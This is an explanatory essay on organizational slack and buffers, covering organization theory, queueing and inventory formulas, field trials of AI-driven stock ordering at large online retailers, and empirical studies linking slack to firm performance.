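# AI managers and organizational slack: what is lost when spare capacity is optimized away

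## What is organizational slack, and what is an AI manager?

Organizational slack is the stock, staff, time and money that an organization holds beyond the minimum it needs for its present output. For example, a shop might expect forty customers an hour on a Tuesday afternoon, which three people can serve, and roster four. If the forecast is right, the fourth person tidies a shelf that could have waited and chats to a regular. An accountant who looks only at this afternoon would probably call that person's wage waste, but a manager who remembers the Tuesday when a coach party arrived and a cashier was off sick might disagree.

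Economists and organization theorists have argued over cases like this since the 1960s. The argument now matters for software too, because programs draw up rosters, order stock and, in some trials, run whole small businesses. Whoever sets up such a program has to decide whether to give the fourth worker any value in the quantity it maximizes.

### Definitions

Richard Cyert and James March popularized the idea of organizational slack in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), which treated a company as a coalition. Managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers each stay only while they get enough out of it, whether in money or in standing. Slack is the difference between the organization's resources and "the payments required to maintain the coalition" (quoted in Suzuki, 2013, *Organizational Slack, Structure, and Learning*). A firm has slack in this sense if it pays a buyer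 more than it would take to keep the buyer, or charges loyal customers less than they would accept. Even very successful organizations kept some slack, although conventional economic theory put it at zero in equilibrium.

In 1981, L. J. Bourgeois shifted the emphasis from payments to purpose by defining slack as a "cushion of actual or potential resources" that lets an organization adjust to pressure from inside or outside and start changes of strategy. Researchers still quote this definition, but it assumes that slack is helpful, and Suzuki applies it only to slack that managers use appropriately. It is therefore of little use for deciding whether a given cushion is waste. *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting* defines slack more neutrally, as the excess of resources allocated over the minimum necessary for the tasks assigned. Under this definition, the fourth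 worker counts as slack whether or not the wage is well spent.

The "minimum" number of staff still depends on a choice. Deschaintre and Bernier-Khedache (2024), who studied staffing at two French industrial firms, point out that staff are surplus only relative to a reference value that people regard as normal. The usual methods for setting that value rely on timing tasks, and critics have long complained that they build in the assumption that staffing needs should be as low as possible. In the shop, three people serving forty customers an hour have four and a half minutes for each. If a decent conversation about a return or a faulty kettle raises the average to six minutes, the shop needs four people, and nobody on the roster is spare.

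### Kinds of slack and forms of buffer

Researchers commonly sort slack by how easily managers can turn it to another use. *Available* slack is liquid and uncommitted, like cash beyond what the coming bills require. *Recoverable* slack is excess cost already in the operation, such as surplus inventory, idle machines or a large head office, and takes some effort to free up. *Potential* slack is what the organization could raise by borrowing or selling shares. (Some researchers call available slack "unabsorbed" and recoverable slack "absorbed".) *The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing ‘Tough’ Environments* (Bradley, Shepherd and Wiklund) notes that borrowing power is less accessible than cash and that inventory is less flexible. The shop's fourth worker is recoverable slack, since saving the wage means changing the roster. Its unused overdraft is potential slack, but not entirely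 dependable, because a bank may withdraw it in the same downturn that makes the shop need it.

A buffer is slack that an organization holds against a particular kind of variation or disruption. It can be stock, spare capacity, time or cash. Stock covers a late delivery or a sudden demand for umbrellas. Spare capacity, in people or machines, covers a rush. Time is a buffer when a workshop promises delivery in ten days for a job that usually takes six. Cash doesn't serve customers directly, but it pays wages in a month without sales and buys replacements after a flood.

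The first three of these come from operations research. Hopp and Spearman, in *The lenses of lean*, define variability as any departure from absolute regularity, planned or unplanned, and hold that some mixture of inventory, capacity and time must buffer it. A manager can choose the mixture but cannot eliminate the buffer while demand and supply still vary. If the shop drops its fourth worker and the coach party arrives, customers queue, and their waiting time becomes the buffer. The shop saves a wage, but its accounts do not record the time its customers lose. Cash comes from the literature on firms and finance, where it is the plainest example of slack.

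### Slack as a useful reserve

Organization theorists give several reasons to think slack is useful. The most familiar is that it absorbs shocks. Cyert and March described how slack stabilizes a firm: it absorbs part of the surplus in good years, which keeps people's expectations from rising too fast, and provides emergency resources in bad years, so the firm can still meet its targets. A company that lets its travel budget and staff numbers grow in a boom can cut them in a slump and report much the same profit.

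Slack also eases conflict. When money is tight, every proposal from one department threatens another, and rivals pick it apart before anyone approves it. A looser budget lets both proposals through. It also pays for experiments, including "projects that would not necessarily be approved in a tight budget", as Cyert and March put it. Slack makes coordination easier as well, since a pile of finished parts between two workshops lets each plan its own week without constantly messaging the other.

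Much of this slack is hard to see. Friedberg, in *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management*, describes it as partly hidden reserves that give people in the firm some room to escape management's constraints. For Cyert and March, slack could build up through bargaining and good years without anyone planning it, and turn out to be useful later.

The managers in the French study planned their slack, or at least defended it knowingly. One firm, which Deschaintre and Bernier-Khedache call WheelsCo, made steel wheels and had 18 permanent employees at the end of 2011. Its chief executive had acquired it in 2010 through a leveraged buyout, a purchase financed largely by debt, and the debt had not yet been repaid when business declined. He tracked utilization, the share of available capacity in use, every month. WheelsCo calculated it by dividing the hours allotted to tasks by the hours workers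 spent on site, and the target was 80 percent. He told the researchers that for two years the firm had kept two workers who were "not absolutely necessary".

He kept the surplus staff partly because orders might pick up and customers expected the same service all the time. He also thought that running with fewer people would overstretch those who remained and "wouldn't be healthy in the long run". The surplus was hard to cut because in so small a firm one person adds 5 to 7 percent to the workforce, and the spare capacity came in "bits of people" spread across several jobs. He preferred to wait until several indicators had pointed the same way for three or four months before he cut even temporary staff.

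The other firm, WeldingCo, had about 1,000 full-time workers and did most of its business in the nuclear industry. Its head of human resources wanted to hire ahead of demand because people can't learn to weld to that industry's standard in 48 hours. The firm aimed to add 200 people, but site managers resisted because their superiors judged them largely on costs. The head of human resources maintained that the company was already turning down orders for lack of staff.

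The study cannot establish that the spare workers paid for themselves, because it relies on a handful of senior people at two firms, which the researchers paired because both had managers who spoke well of surplus staff. It does show that a manager who sees the utilization figures and has debt to service can still deliberately choose to keep slack.

### Slack as shelter for poor management

In agency theory, managers are agents who run the firm on behalf of its shareholders, but the two groups' interests differ. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argued that managers gain from making a firm larger than it should be. Growth puts more resources under their control, their pay tends to rise with sales, and a firm that rewards middle managers with promotions needs new posts to promote them into. Spare cash lets managers pursue this growth without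 outside scrutiny, because a firm that finances its own projects doesn't have to persuade lenders or investors to fund them.

Jensen's target was *free cash flow*, the cash left over after a firm has funded every project with a positive net present value, meaning every project whose future returns, discounted at the cost of capital, exceed its cost. His main example was the American oil industry after the price rises of the 1970s. The companies had a great deal of cash and too much capacity, yet they kept exploring although average returns were below the cost of capital. He cited estimates that what they found was worth from less than 60 cents to 90 cents per dollar spent. They also bought businesses they did not understand, as when Mobil went into retailing and Exxon into office equipment. Jensen's remedy was debt, because managers can break a promise to pay dividends, but lenders can take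 a firm that misses its interest payments to bankruptcy court. He granted that debt has its own costs, including bankruptcy, and that its discipline matters less for a fast-growing firm with good projects and no cash left over.

A shop's emergency fund is not obviously free cash flow in this sense. If the fund prevents a closure that would cost more than the fund does, holding it is arguably a project with positive value. But Jensen raises the difficulty that a manager who wants a bigger empire will describe the money in the same words as one who wants a prudent reserve. Suzuki suggests that the agency view may also be too optimistic in assuming that shareholders know at least as well as managers how to raise the firm's value.

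Harvey Leibenstein (1966) focused less on motives than on effort. He used the term *X-inefficiency* for the gap between what a firm gets out of its people, machines and materials and what it could get. He drew on reports from International Labour Organization productivity missions to factories in several countries. The missions rearranged plant layouts, changed work methods and controlled waste, mostly without new capital, and unit costs frequently fell by more than 25 percent. At an Israeli refrigerator assembly works, output per worker rose by 75 percent. Leibenstein acknowledged that nobody had shown these firms to be representative. Some of them went back to the old methods after the advisers left, which suggests that ignorance did not fully explain the inefficiency. "Neither individuals nor firms work as hard", he concluded, or search for information as effectively, as they could. On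 this account, the fourth worker may be in the shop simply because nobody has examined the roster closely.

Leibenstein's theory met fierce criticism, above all from the economist George Stigler, who defended the classical assumption that firms minimize costs (Perelman 2011, *Retrospectives*). Stigler objected more specifically that Leibenstein never asked where the "inefficient" resources went. An hour that adds nothing to the firm's output may still produce something that somebody values.

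Bogetoft and Kerstens (2022), in *Distinguishing Useful and Wasteful Slack*, take up that objection and try to divide the two sorts of slack by calculation. Spending is wasteful, on their test, when the organization could have had the same output and also the same slack for less money. The rest is rationalizable, and the measure is a ratio:

share of rationalizable costs = rationalizable cost ÷ total cost

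Suppose the shop spends 1,000 euros a day but could have had the same sales, spare hours and full stockroom for 920. Its share is 0.92, and the other 80 euros are waste whether or not the fourth worker is worth employing. The test concerns the composition of slack rather than its amount, so a firm can pass with a lot of slack or fail with little. By design, it assumes in the firm's favour that the slack was worth having, so the shopkeeper cannot use it to judge whether the fourth wage was well spent.

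### The lean argument

Lean production, a name for methods derived largely from Toyota's, objects to stock because it hides faults, a charge that neither agency theory nor Leibenstein makes. In an account from the Lean Enterprise Institute, a Japanese visitor draws a lake with rocks in it for a company's senior managers. The water is inventory, the rocks are problems, and lowering the water exposes the rocks. For example, if a factory machine breaks down for an hour and the next station has a day's worth of parts, nobody downstream notices and the machine keeps breaking down. If the next station has only half an hour's worth, it stops, and somebody has to find out why.

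This is a good argument about learning, but it depends on somebody repairing the machine. If the factory removes the stock and leaves the fault in place, it gets only the stoppages. Lean manuals also list seven kinds of waste, including inventory and waiting, and on a literal reading the fourth worker is waste. Hopp and Spearman find the list neither precise nor valuable, because it offers no guidance on causes. Their own version of lean reduces variability and then looks for the lowest-cost mix of buffers against what remains. Toyota seems to have worked this way. According to *Three Types of Supply Chain Buffers* (Watson, 2013), it fixed its manufacturing schedules to cut variability and also left four hours between two eight-hour shifts, which is a capacity buffer.

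### AI managers

All these theories concern human managers, who may keep a reserve out of prudence, habit or self-interest. An AI manager is a system that makes operating decisions such as ordering, staffing or budgeting. The three main kinds differ in how a reserve could enter their decisions.

Conventional optimizers are the oldest and most common kind. A rostering program controls who works when. It converts a forecast of customers for each part of the day into a number of staff, then searches for the set of shifts that covers those numbers at the lowest wage cost while respecting rest periods and contracts. A replenishment program controls how much to order and on what day. Many follow an *order-up-to policy*, which means ordering enough to bring stock on hand and on order, less unfilled customer orders, back to a fixed target. The usual aim is to minimize the combined cost of holding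 goods and running out of them, or to hold as little as possible while meeting a set level of service. Both kinds of program can include an explicit buffer. The replenishment target normally contains *safety stock*, which is stock above expected demand to cover uncertainty in demand or delivery, and a shopkeeper can set a minimum of four staff in the rostering program.

A learned policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, developed through reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. The program runs a simulated shop or warehouse many thousands of times and receives a score after each step, typically sales revenue minus the costs of purchasing, storage and missed sales. Training adjusts the policy toward actions that lead to higher total scores. The policy may control the same orders as a replenishment program, set prices, or divide goods among branches.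 It needs no explicit setting for safety stock. Any reserve it keeps is implicit in its orders and depends on which problems the simulation included.

Language-model agents are the newest kind of AI manager. A large language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. It becomes an agent when software lets it act repeatedly through tools, for instance to email suppliers, change prices or make payments. Its objective is usually a plain-language instruction, such as to run a shop at a profit, and the instruction need not mention keeping a reserve. The people testing the agent may then score it by the money in the account at the end. It can control much more than the other two kinds, including stock, prices and cash together, and sometimes hiring.

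In each case the system works toward a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what its owners want. The shopkeeper wants a business that is still there in ten years, with customers who come back, but the rostering program works to reduce weekly wage cost. That cost can fall while the shop loses *resilience*, the ability to keep working through a disruption and to recover from it. A shop shows some resilience if it stays open with a cashier off sick, or if it closes after a flood and reopens within the week. The shopkeeper sees the wage bill every week but may go years without a flood that tests the shop's resilience.

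## How much spare capacity is enough, and can better forecasts replace it?

How much spare capacity a shop needs depends on how unevenly customers and deliveries arrive, and on how serious it is when someone has to wait or go without. Operations researchers can calculate the two buffers that AI managers most often control, using queueing theory for staff and machines and inventory theory for stock. The same calculations show that better forecasts can replace much of a buffer, which is the best argument for letting software cut slack. But the part they replace covers day-to-day uncertainty.

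### Why waits lengthen so fast near full use

Suppose a shop has one till. Customers arrive at random around a steady average rate, and the time each one takes at the till is random too. (Formally, service times and the gaps between arrivals both follow exponential distributions, which makes this the simplest model in queueing theory.) Let u be utilization, here the share of time the cashier spends serving. If we measure time in units of one average service, u customers arrive per unit on average.

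If the average wait before service is w, a customer spends w + 1 units in the shop. According to Little's law, a general result about queues, the average number of people in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time they stay. The shop therefore contains u × (w + 1) people on average. A new arrival finds that many ahead and waits one average service for each of them. This holds even for the person already at the till, because with exponential service times the part still to come is on average as long as a fresh service. So w = u × (w + 1), and solving for w gives

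average wait = u ÷ (1 − u) service times

At 80 percent utilization the average wait is 4 service times, at 90 percent it is 9, and at 95 percent it is 19. If a service takes three minutes, those waits are 12, 27 and 57 minutes. Going from 90 to 95 percent cuts the shop's idle time by 24 minutes in an eight-hour day and adds half an hour to the average customer's wait.

The wait climbs like this because a cashier can't save idle time for later. Ten quiet minutes at eleven o'clock don't shorten the queue at noon, and after each rush the queue shrinks only as fast as the spare capacity allows. At 95 percent, the next rush often comes before the last one has cleared. These figures are long-run averages. A shop that opens empty each morning would usually close before its queue grew that long, but a repair workshop that carries its backlog overnight can build up to the full average wait.

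Several people serving one queue do better than one person alone, because a slow transaction at one till doesn't hold up everybody. Suppose each customer in the shop with forty customers an hour takes four minutes on average. Three people are then busy 89 percent of the time, and A. K. Erlang's standard formula for queues with several servers gives an average wait of about nine and a half minutes. With the fourth person on the roster, they are busy 67 percent of the time and the average wait falls to just over one minute.

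Real arrivals and service times may be more or less regular than this. In 1961 the mathematician John Kingman published an approximation that covers the general case for a single server:

average wait ≈ [u ÷ (1 − u)] × [(ca² + cs²) ÷ 2] × average service time

Here ca is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by their mean, and cs is the same ratio for service times. In the simplest queue both equal 1, so the middle term is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. Because the three terms multiply, the same variability adds far more waiting when spare capacity is scarce. If cs doubles to 2 while ca stays at 1, the middle term becomes 2.5, and the wait rises from 1 service time to 2.5 at 50 percent utilization and from 19 to 47.5 at 95 percent.

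Conversely, halving both ratios cuts the middle term to a quarter. The operation can then run at 94 percent utilization with the same wait it had at 80 percent, so it needs only 6 percent spare capacity instead of 20. No single target, such as the 80 percent at the French wheel maker WheelsCo, can therefore be right for every operation.

All of these waits arise even though the manager knows the average arrival rate exactly, because a forecast that forty people will come between two and three o'clock doesn't space them evenly through the hour. A rostering program can still use forecasts to schedule more staff for a busy Saturday and fewer for a quiet Tuesday, which stops utilization from swinging between extremes. To reduce the variability in arrivals, the shop has to change when people come, for instance with appointments or delivery slots. Software can do that too, but some randomness will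 remain, and at high utilization even a little causes long waits.

### How much stock to hold

A shop can store goods, so the calculation for stock is different. Suppose that being one unit short costs the shop 19 euros, counting the lost profit and some allowance for a customer who may not return, and that one unit left over costs 1 euro. Adding a unit to the order saves 19 euros if demand turns out to exceed the existing stock and wastes 1 euro if it doesn't. The shop should keep adding units until the two expected amounts balance, which happens when the chance of having enough is 19 ÷ 20, or 0.95. This is the *critical ratio*:

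critical ratio = cost of one unit short ÷ (cost of one unit short + cost of one unit left over)

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model ordering agents against the conventional rule, which uses the same ratio with profit margin and holding cost as the two costs. The ratio is below 1 whenever leftovers cost anything, so even a perfectly run shop sometimes runs out. At a ratio of 0.95, it runs out in one ordering cycle out of twenty.

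Safety stock turns that chance into a number of units. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution and are independent from one day to the next, then

safety stock = z × standard deviation of daily error × √(lead time in days)

where lead time is the wait between order and delivery, and z is how many standard deviations above the mean the stock must reach to give the required chance. For a ratio of 0.95, z is about 1.645. The square root appears because independent errors partly cancel: a day of high sales in the lead time is often followed by a low one, so four days carry only twice the uncertainty of one.

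Say the shop sells 100 units a day on average, with a standard deviation of 20 and a lead time of 4 days. It needs 1.645 × 20 × 2, or about 66 units of safety stock, on top of the 400 it expects to sell before the delivery comes. (A shop that orders only once a week has to cover the week between orders as well.)

The standard deviation in the formula is that of the forecast error, which may be much smaller than the variation in sales. If umbrellas sell five times as fast in the rain and the shop has a good weather forecast, most of that variation needs no buffer. Suppose better software halves the error to 10 units a day. Safety stock then falls by half, to about 33 units, and the chance of running out is still one in twenty. The shop no longer needs the other 33 units, which were useful slack under the old forecast.

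The same fall in stock can have a much worse cause. Suppose the person who sets up the program counts only the immediate profit on a missed sale, 4 euros, and leaves out the customers who never come back. The critical ratio drops to 4 ÷ 5, or 0.80, and z drops to 0.84. Safety stock falls to about 34 units, although the forecast has not improved, and the shop now runs out in one cycle out of five. A manager who looked only at the stockroom could not distinguish this from the first case.

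### Information in place of slack

Organization theorists recognized that better information can replace slack long before neural networks were used to order stock. Galbraith (1974), in *Organization Design*, started from Herbert Simon's work on the limits of human reasoning and asked why uncertain tasks call for different forms of organization. The more uncertain a task is, the more often people have to revise their plans while they carry it out. An organization can revise less often by holding slack, such as longer delivery times or more stock, so that a small deviation needs no new decision. Or it can get better at handling information, for example with computer systems that update the plan more often. Galbraith added that if it does neither, it gets slack anyway, in the form of late deliveries and overspent budgets.

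Milgrom and Roberts (1989), in *Communication and inventory as substitutes in organizing production*, argued that firms can use communication in place of inventory, so they should hold less stock when communication gets cheaper. Dudley and Lasserre, in *Information As Substitute for Inventories*, thought this had already happened in North American manufacturing. Stocks had fallen relative to sales without the increase in unfilled orders and price swings that some models predicted. Dudley and Lasserre suggested that firms had bought more communication because it had become relatively cheap, and they tested this explanation on Canadian data.

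If better forecasts can replace spare stock, an AI manager that orders stock continues an old trend. It takes in more information than a human buyer could about promotions, seasons and stock already on its way, and it can revise orders for a million products at a time. A firm that installed such a system but kept its old buffers would pay twice for the same protection.

### What learned ordering systems have done in the field

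Large online retailers have tried this on live stock, and Amazon's system is the oldest well-documented case. In *Deep Inventory Management* (2022), Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues trained a policy in a simulation that replayed two years of the company's sales history, scoring it on sales revenue minus purchasing cost. Sales records understate demand when an item is out of stock, so the team estimated the missing demand from the number of people who viewed the product's page. On a scale where perfect foresight would score 100, the conventional rule scored about 65 in the simulation and the learned policy about 79. A simple adjustment to the conventional rule raised its score to 74, so much of the gain did not need a neural network. Amazon then ran a randomized trial on 10,000 products.

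Alibaba's system is far larger. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a single neural network that by October 2025 set replenishment for all the products Alibaba itself sells on Tmall, across more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. The network learns a target stock level for each combination and orders enough to reach it. The team found that building in this old rule, known as an order-up-to policy, made training faster and the results better.

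Alibaba's training objective combined two measures in place of a critical ratio, because nobody can observe the sales that a stockout prevents, which makes the cost of being short hard to estimate. The stockout rate is the share of days that end with nothing left. Turnover time is average stock divided by average daily sales, or roughly how many days the stock would last. One percentage point of stockout rate counted for about two days of turnover time. The company chose that exchange rate for a million stocks at once, and it determines how much a buffer is worth, as a critical ratio would.

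The newest trial comes from JD.com, another Chinese online retailer. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ORPR*, trained a network to imitate the orders a conventional optimization model would have produced with hindsight, then refined it with reinforcement learning. In September 2025 the network took over ordering for 331 snack products.

| Trial | Source | Compared with | Stock | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
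| Amazon, 26 weeks | Madeka and colleagues | Randomly assigned products under the existing system | Down 12 percent, give or take 6 | No detectable change in revenue |
| Alibaba pilot, July 2024 | Xie and colleagues | The other 90 percent of imported products, before and after | Down 9.53 days | Stockout rate down 0.83 points |
| Alibaba rollout, April 2025 | Xie and colleagues | Simulation of the old system in the same month | Down 1 day (imported), 2 days (domestic) | No distinguishable change in stockout rate |
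| Alibaba, July–August 2025 | Xie and colleagues | The same months of 2024 | Turnover time down 20 percent | Stockout rate reportedly no worse |
| JD.com, September 2025 | Zhao and colleagues | Similar products under the existing system | Down 5.27 days | In-stock rate up 2.29 points |

All of these systems held less stock, and none of the trials found that customers went without products more often. Amazon's result is the most convincing because it used random assignment. Alibaba's pilot is the least convincing, despite its large numbers, because the company "cherry-picked" products with obvious problems, and products picked at their worst tend to improve anyway. The April figures are more modest and probably more accurate. The summer comparison controls for very little. JD.com's managers also chose the products, favouring those with little human intervention. When Zhao and colleagues also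 allowed for the difference between the two groups a year earlier, the gain in turnover shrank to 4.07 days and the gain in availability to 0.47 points.

The field results do not include lost sales. Amazon measured revenue, Alibaba counted days that ended without stock, and JD.com left stockout losses out of its experiment because it could not infer what customers would have bought. Any of these measures could miss a small loss, but they would probably show a large one.

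*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence before Alibaba's deployment as limited to benchmarks. That overlooks Amazon's trial, though no earlier case comes close to Alibaba's in scale. Research at Amazon has continued. In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025), Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues applied the method to perishable goods and to products with two sources of supply. They built known features of the best policies into the network, much as Alibaba did.

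The savings are smaller than the percentages suggest. Assuming an average inventory worth 5 billion yuan, Alibaba estimated that the April rollout cut inventory by 7 percent, or 350 million yuan, and saved about 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs, which is less than 4 percent a year of the value of the stock removed. Lower storage and spoilage costs would add to the saving. Still, a buffer that costs so little to finance only has to prevent an occasional large loss to pay for itself, and the trials were not designed to test whether it does.

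### What better forecasts cannot cover

The shop in the earlier example sells 100 units a day and, we can assume, normally gets a delivery every morning. If a flood closes the supplier's road and stops deliveries for five days, the shop will be 500 units short, and either safety stock will run out on the first day. The old stock covers 66 of the missing units, so the shop turns customers away for the other 434. The smaller stock that the better forecast allows covers only 33, which raises the lost sales to 467 units.

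The formula fails here because it assumes that forecast errors go both ways and partly cancel, which is why the safety stock grows only with the square root of time. In a stoppage, every day's shortfall has the same cause and the same sign, so the shortfalls add up. Covering 500 units would require a z of 12.5, and under a normal distribution the probability of such an error has more than thirty zeros after the decimal point. Once the software has halved the daily error, the required z is 25. Better forecasts of ordinary days therefore make a stoppage look even less plausible to anyone who judges it by those days.

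Deliveries that are merely erratic fall somewhere between. When lead time varies, the textbook formula becomes

safety stock = z × √(lead time × daily error² + mean daily demand² × lead-time error²)

If the shop's four-day lead time has a standard deviation of one day, safety stock rises from 66 units to about 177. Halving the demand forecast error then lowers it only to 168, because nearly all the uncertainty is in the supply. Such a shop would gain much more from a reliable supplier, or from early warning of late deliveries, than from a better demand forecast.

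The retailers' training methods simplified how suppliers behave. Amazon's simulation included random lead times but assumed that suppliers always delivered the full quantity. Madeka and colleagues point out that a policy that always buys more might do better in reality, because its extra stock would cover the weeks when suppliers fall short. In the simulation, that stock could only cost money. Alibaba trained its policy on fixed lead times, and Xie and colleagues warn that such a policy may keep too little stock if actual lead times are highly random. They also report that the policy worked well in live use, where lead times did vary, and that in their experience a simpler model that trains well beats a more realistic one that doesn't. That judgment is reasonable for the variation Alibaba met during live use, but it doesn't show how the policy would perform in a long stoppage.

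JD.com had a milder version of the same problem with a major promotion, even though the date was known in advance. When Zhao and colleagues tested their model on data from the promotion, it ordered too little stock ahead of the surge because most of its training data came from routine days. It still beat the company's existing system, cutting stockout costs by 14 percent. A version given extra training on a small set of expert decisions held about 0.4 days' more stock and did better, cutting stockout costs by 17.6 percent compared with the existing system.

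In principle, the critical-ratio reasoning applies to stoppages too. If holding a unit for a year costs a tenth of what it costs to be short of one, a reserve against a five-day stop pays for itself when such stops happen more than once in ten years. But that frequency is hard to estimate. Alibaba aims to retrain its policy about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data, and a once-in-ten-years event falls inside a given 90-day window about one time in forty. A large retailer has an advantage over the shopkeeper because it deals with thousands of suppliers and can estimate the failure rate from all of them together. This works for a fire at a single factory, but much less well for a closed port or a pandemic, which hits thousands of products at once and adds only one event to the record.

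A shop can prepare for a stoppage without keeping 500 units in the stockroom. If a second supplier can deliver within two days, the shop needs only 200 units, and for a product that spoils quickly, the second supplier may be the only practical choice. Cash or longer promised delivery times can also cover part of the gap. Each of these is a different kind of slack from safety stock, and someone has to choose it based on a judgment about rare events, which can be made with methods other than the daily forecast.

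Spare capacity also affects how quickly a business recovers from a stoppage, at least where customers wait for their orders. Suppose a workshop closes for five days while work keeps coming in at its usual rate. At utilization u, it reopens with a backlog of 5 × u days of work. New work leaves only 1 − u of each day's capacity free to clear that backlog, so recovery takes 5 × u ÷ (1 − u) days. The ratio u ÷ (1 − u) also appears in the formula for the ordinary queue. The workshop catches up in 20 days at 80 percent utilization, 45 days at 90 percent and 95 days at 95 percent, however well it predicted the orders.

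## Do organizations with more slack do better?

Managers can use queueing and inventory formulas to calculate what a buffer is worth, but only if they know how often problems occur and what they cost, and few do. Management researchers have instead compared firms that hold more slack with firms that hold less. Firms with more slack perform better on average, though probably partly because success gives them spare money and people. Studies of layoffs and supply disruptions provide better evidence of cause and effect, and they support particular buffers much more strongly than slack in general.

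### The average correlation

*Slack Resources and Firm Performance* (Daniel, Lohrke and colleagues, 2004), a meta-analysis, put results from 80 samples in 66 earlier studies on a common scale and averaged them. The samples contained 54,249 observations. Financial performance rose with all three types of slack: available (such as cash), recoverable (such as surplus stock) and potential (room to borrow). The link was weaker for recoverable slack, and the link for potential slack was stronger in studies that compared each firm with its own industry. That is plausible, since a supermarket and a drug company may carry very different debts for reasons unrelated to how cautiously they are run.

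The link between slack and performance can be real but weak. Among 951 new Swedish manufacturers, Bradley and colleagues found a correlation of 0.23 between a firm's cash, relative to its industry, and its operating profit a year later. Squaring that correlation gives 0.05, so differences in cash were associated with about 5 percent of the variation in profit, before controlling for firm size.

Daniel and colleagues called for research on how firms turn slack into results, which a correlation between the two doesn't show. Fifteen years later, *How Competitive Action Mediates the Resource Slack–Performance Relationship* (Carnes, Xu and colleagues, 2019) offered a partial answer. It combined published results into a model in which slack leads to competitive moves and the moves lead to performance. The model included competitive aggressiveness, which is roughly how many moves a firm makes against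 its rivals and how quickly, and competitive complexity, which is how varied the moves are. For example, a shop with money to spare might cut prices, open on Sundays and start home deliveries before a nearby rival responds.

Carnes and colleagues found that these moves carried part of the effect of slack but not all. The remainder may include the cushioning that Cyert and March described. If Carnes and colleagues are right, some of the value of slack comes from spending it, and a reserve that nobody may touch wouldn't provide that value. But their model is built from correlations, so it can't establish that the slack came before the success.

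Good performance can also create slack. A firm with a popular product ends the year with more cash, a better credit rating and perhaps a few more people than it needs. It then has another good year because the product is still popular. A researcher who compares it with a struggling rival will find that the firm with more slack is more profitable, even if the slack didn't contribute to the profit.

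For inventory, the bias can go in the opposite direction. Researchers often measure inventory slack as inventory divided by sales, so a firm that suddenly loses customers appears to gain slack just as its profits fall. Cash may therefore look more useful than it is, and inventory may look less useful than it is.

The usual precaution is to measure slack in one year and performance in the next. If slack takes time to affect performance, this lag should also strengthen the correlation. Daniel and colleagues expected that result but did not find it for recoverable or potential slack. Even a strong lagged correlation would not show that slack improves performance, because a popular product can easily explain both last year's cash and this year's profit.

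### Is there a best amount?

If a little slack lets firms experiment and a lot of it makes managers complacent, performance should rise with slack up to some level and then fall. Tan and Peng (2003), in *Organizational slack and firm performance during economic transitions*, reported this upside-down U in China, using a survey of 57 firms and archival data on 1,532. Organization theory, which predicts that slack helps performance, fit the results better for available slack, while agency theory, which predicts that slack harms it, fit better for recoverable slack. But Tan (2003), in *Curvilinear Relationship Between Organizational Slack and Firm Performance*, used 1995–96 records of large and medium state enterprises and found that both kinds helped, again with a curved relationship between slack and performance.

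Researchers usually test for such a curve by fitting an equation with a squared term:

performance = a + b × slack + c × slack²

A negative c means the line bends downward. The peak lies where slack equals −b ÷ (2c), which may be a level no firm in the sample holds. For example, with slack measured in weeks of stock, b = 4 and c = −0.1, the peak is at 20 weeks. If no firm holds more than eight weeks, the data show only that each extra week helps a little less than the one before.

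Argilés-Bosch, Garcia-Blandón and colleagues, in *An empirical analysis on the curvilinear relationship between slack and firm performance*, checked where the turning points fell. They used accounts from 1,453 US industrial firms between 1979 and 2009, and measured each kind of slack in standard deviations from the average for the firm's industry that year.

| Slack measure | Turning point for next year's return on assets | Turning point for next year's sales growth |
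|---|---|---|
| Inventory ÷ sales | 6.5 above average | No curve |
| Plant and equipment ÷ sales | 3.5 above | 4.6 above |
| Selling and administrative costs ÷ sales | 5.5 below | 3.5 below |
| Working capital ÷ assets | No curve | 2.2 below |
| Cash ÷ assets | No curve | 3.8 above |
| Equity ÷ debt | 0.9 above | 3.3 above |

Only one of these is a usable optimum. Return on assets peaked at a ratio of equity to debt that was higher than in about 90 percent of observations. In every other case the turning point, or its margin of error, lay outside the range of the data, so performance only rose or fell with slack, at a changing rate. More inventory, plant and overhead went with lower profitability the next year but faster sales growth, while more working capital went with higher profitability but slower growth. A firm that wants to grow and one that wants to raise its return could therefore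 draw opposite conclusions about how much of each to hold.

Studies disagree partly because they measure slack differently. Bradley and colleagues use "financial slack" to mean cash, while Argilés-Bosch and colleagues use it to mean working capital, which is current assets minus current liabilities. Working capital includes unsold stock, so more unsold stock raises both their inventory measure and their financial one.

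The measure of success also matters. Suppose a shop has assets of 100,000 euros and earns 10,000 a year, a return of 10 percent. If the owner adds a cash reserve of 25,000 euros, the return drops to 8 percent although the shop earns as much as before. Argilés-Bosch and colleagues used return on assets and left out financial income, so even interest on the reserve would not count. They found mainly negative effects of cash. Bradley and colleagues measured profit in money instead of as a percentage of assets, and found mainly positive effects.

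The choice of firms can also affect the results. To get a stable group, Argilés-Bosch and colleagues kept only firms with at least twenty years of data. If a reserve mainly helps a firm survive one terrible year, a sample of long survivors will mostly miss that benefit. Bradley and colleagues instead followed new firms in selected Swedish manufacturing industries from their start in 1994 until 2002, and adjusted for those that dropped out.

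Cash helped these new firms most in markets that were both stable and slow-growing, though one might expect a cushion to matter most where conditions change quickly. Bradley and colleagues had predicted this result because outside investors prefer fast-changing industries, so a newcomer making wood products in a flat market has to pay for its own experiments. In stable markets, the benefit tapered off as cash grew.

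How far a business can safely cut its stock seems to depend on its size. Research described in Mays Business School's *Empty shelves vs. excess product* (2018) found that some retailers had cut stock too far and had to back off. Small retailers lost efficiency sooner than large ones as they cut stock, perhaps because a large chain can respond faster when demand exceeds what it has in stock.

### Firms that cut on purpose

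When a firm deliberately removes slack, at least the order of events is clear. *Reducing slack* (Love and Nohria, 2005) followed downsizings at the 100 largest American industrial firms from 1977 to 1993. Cuts were more likely to improve performance when the firm started with a lot of slack, when managers redesigned the organization as well as cutting staff, and when they acted while performance was steady or improving.

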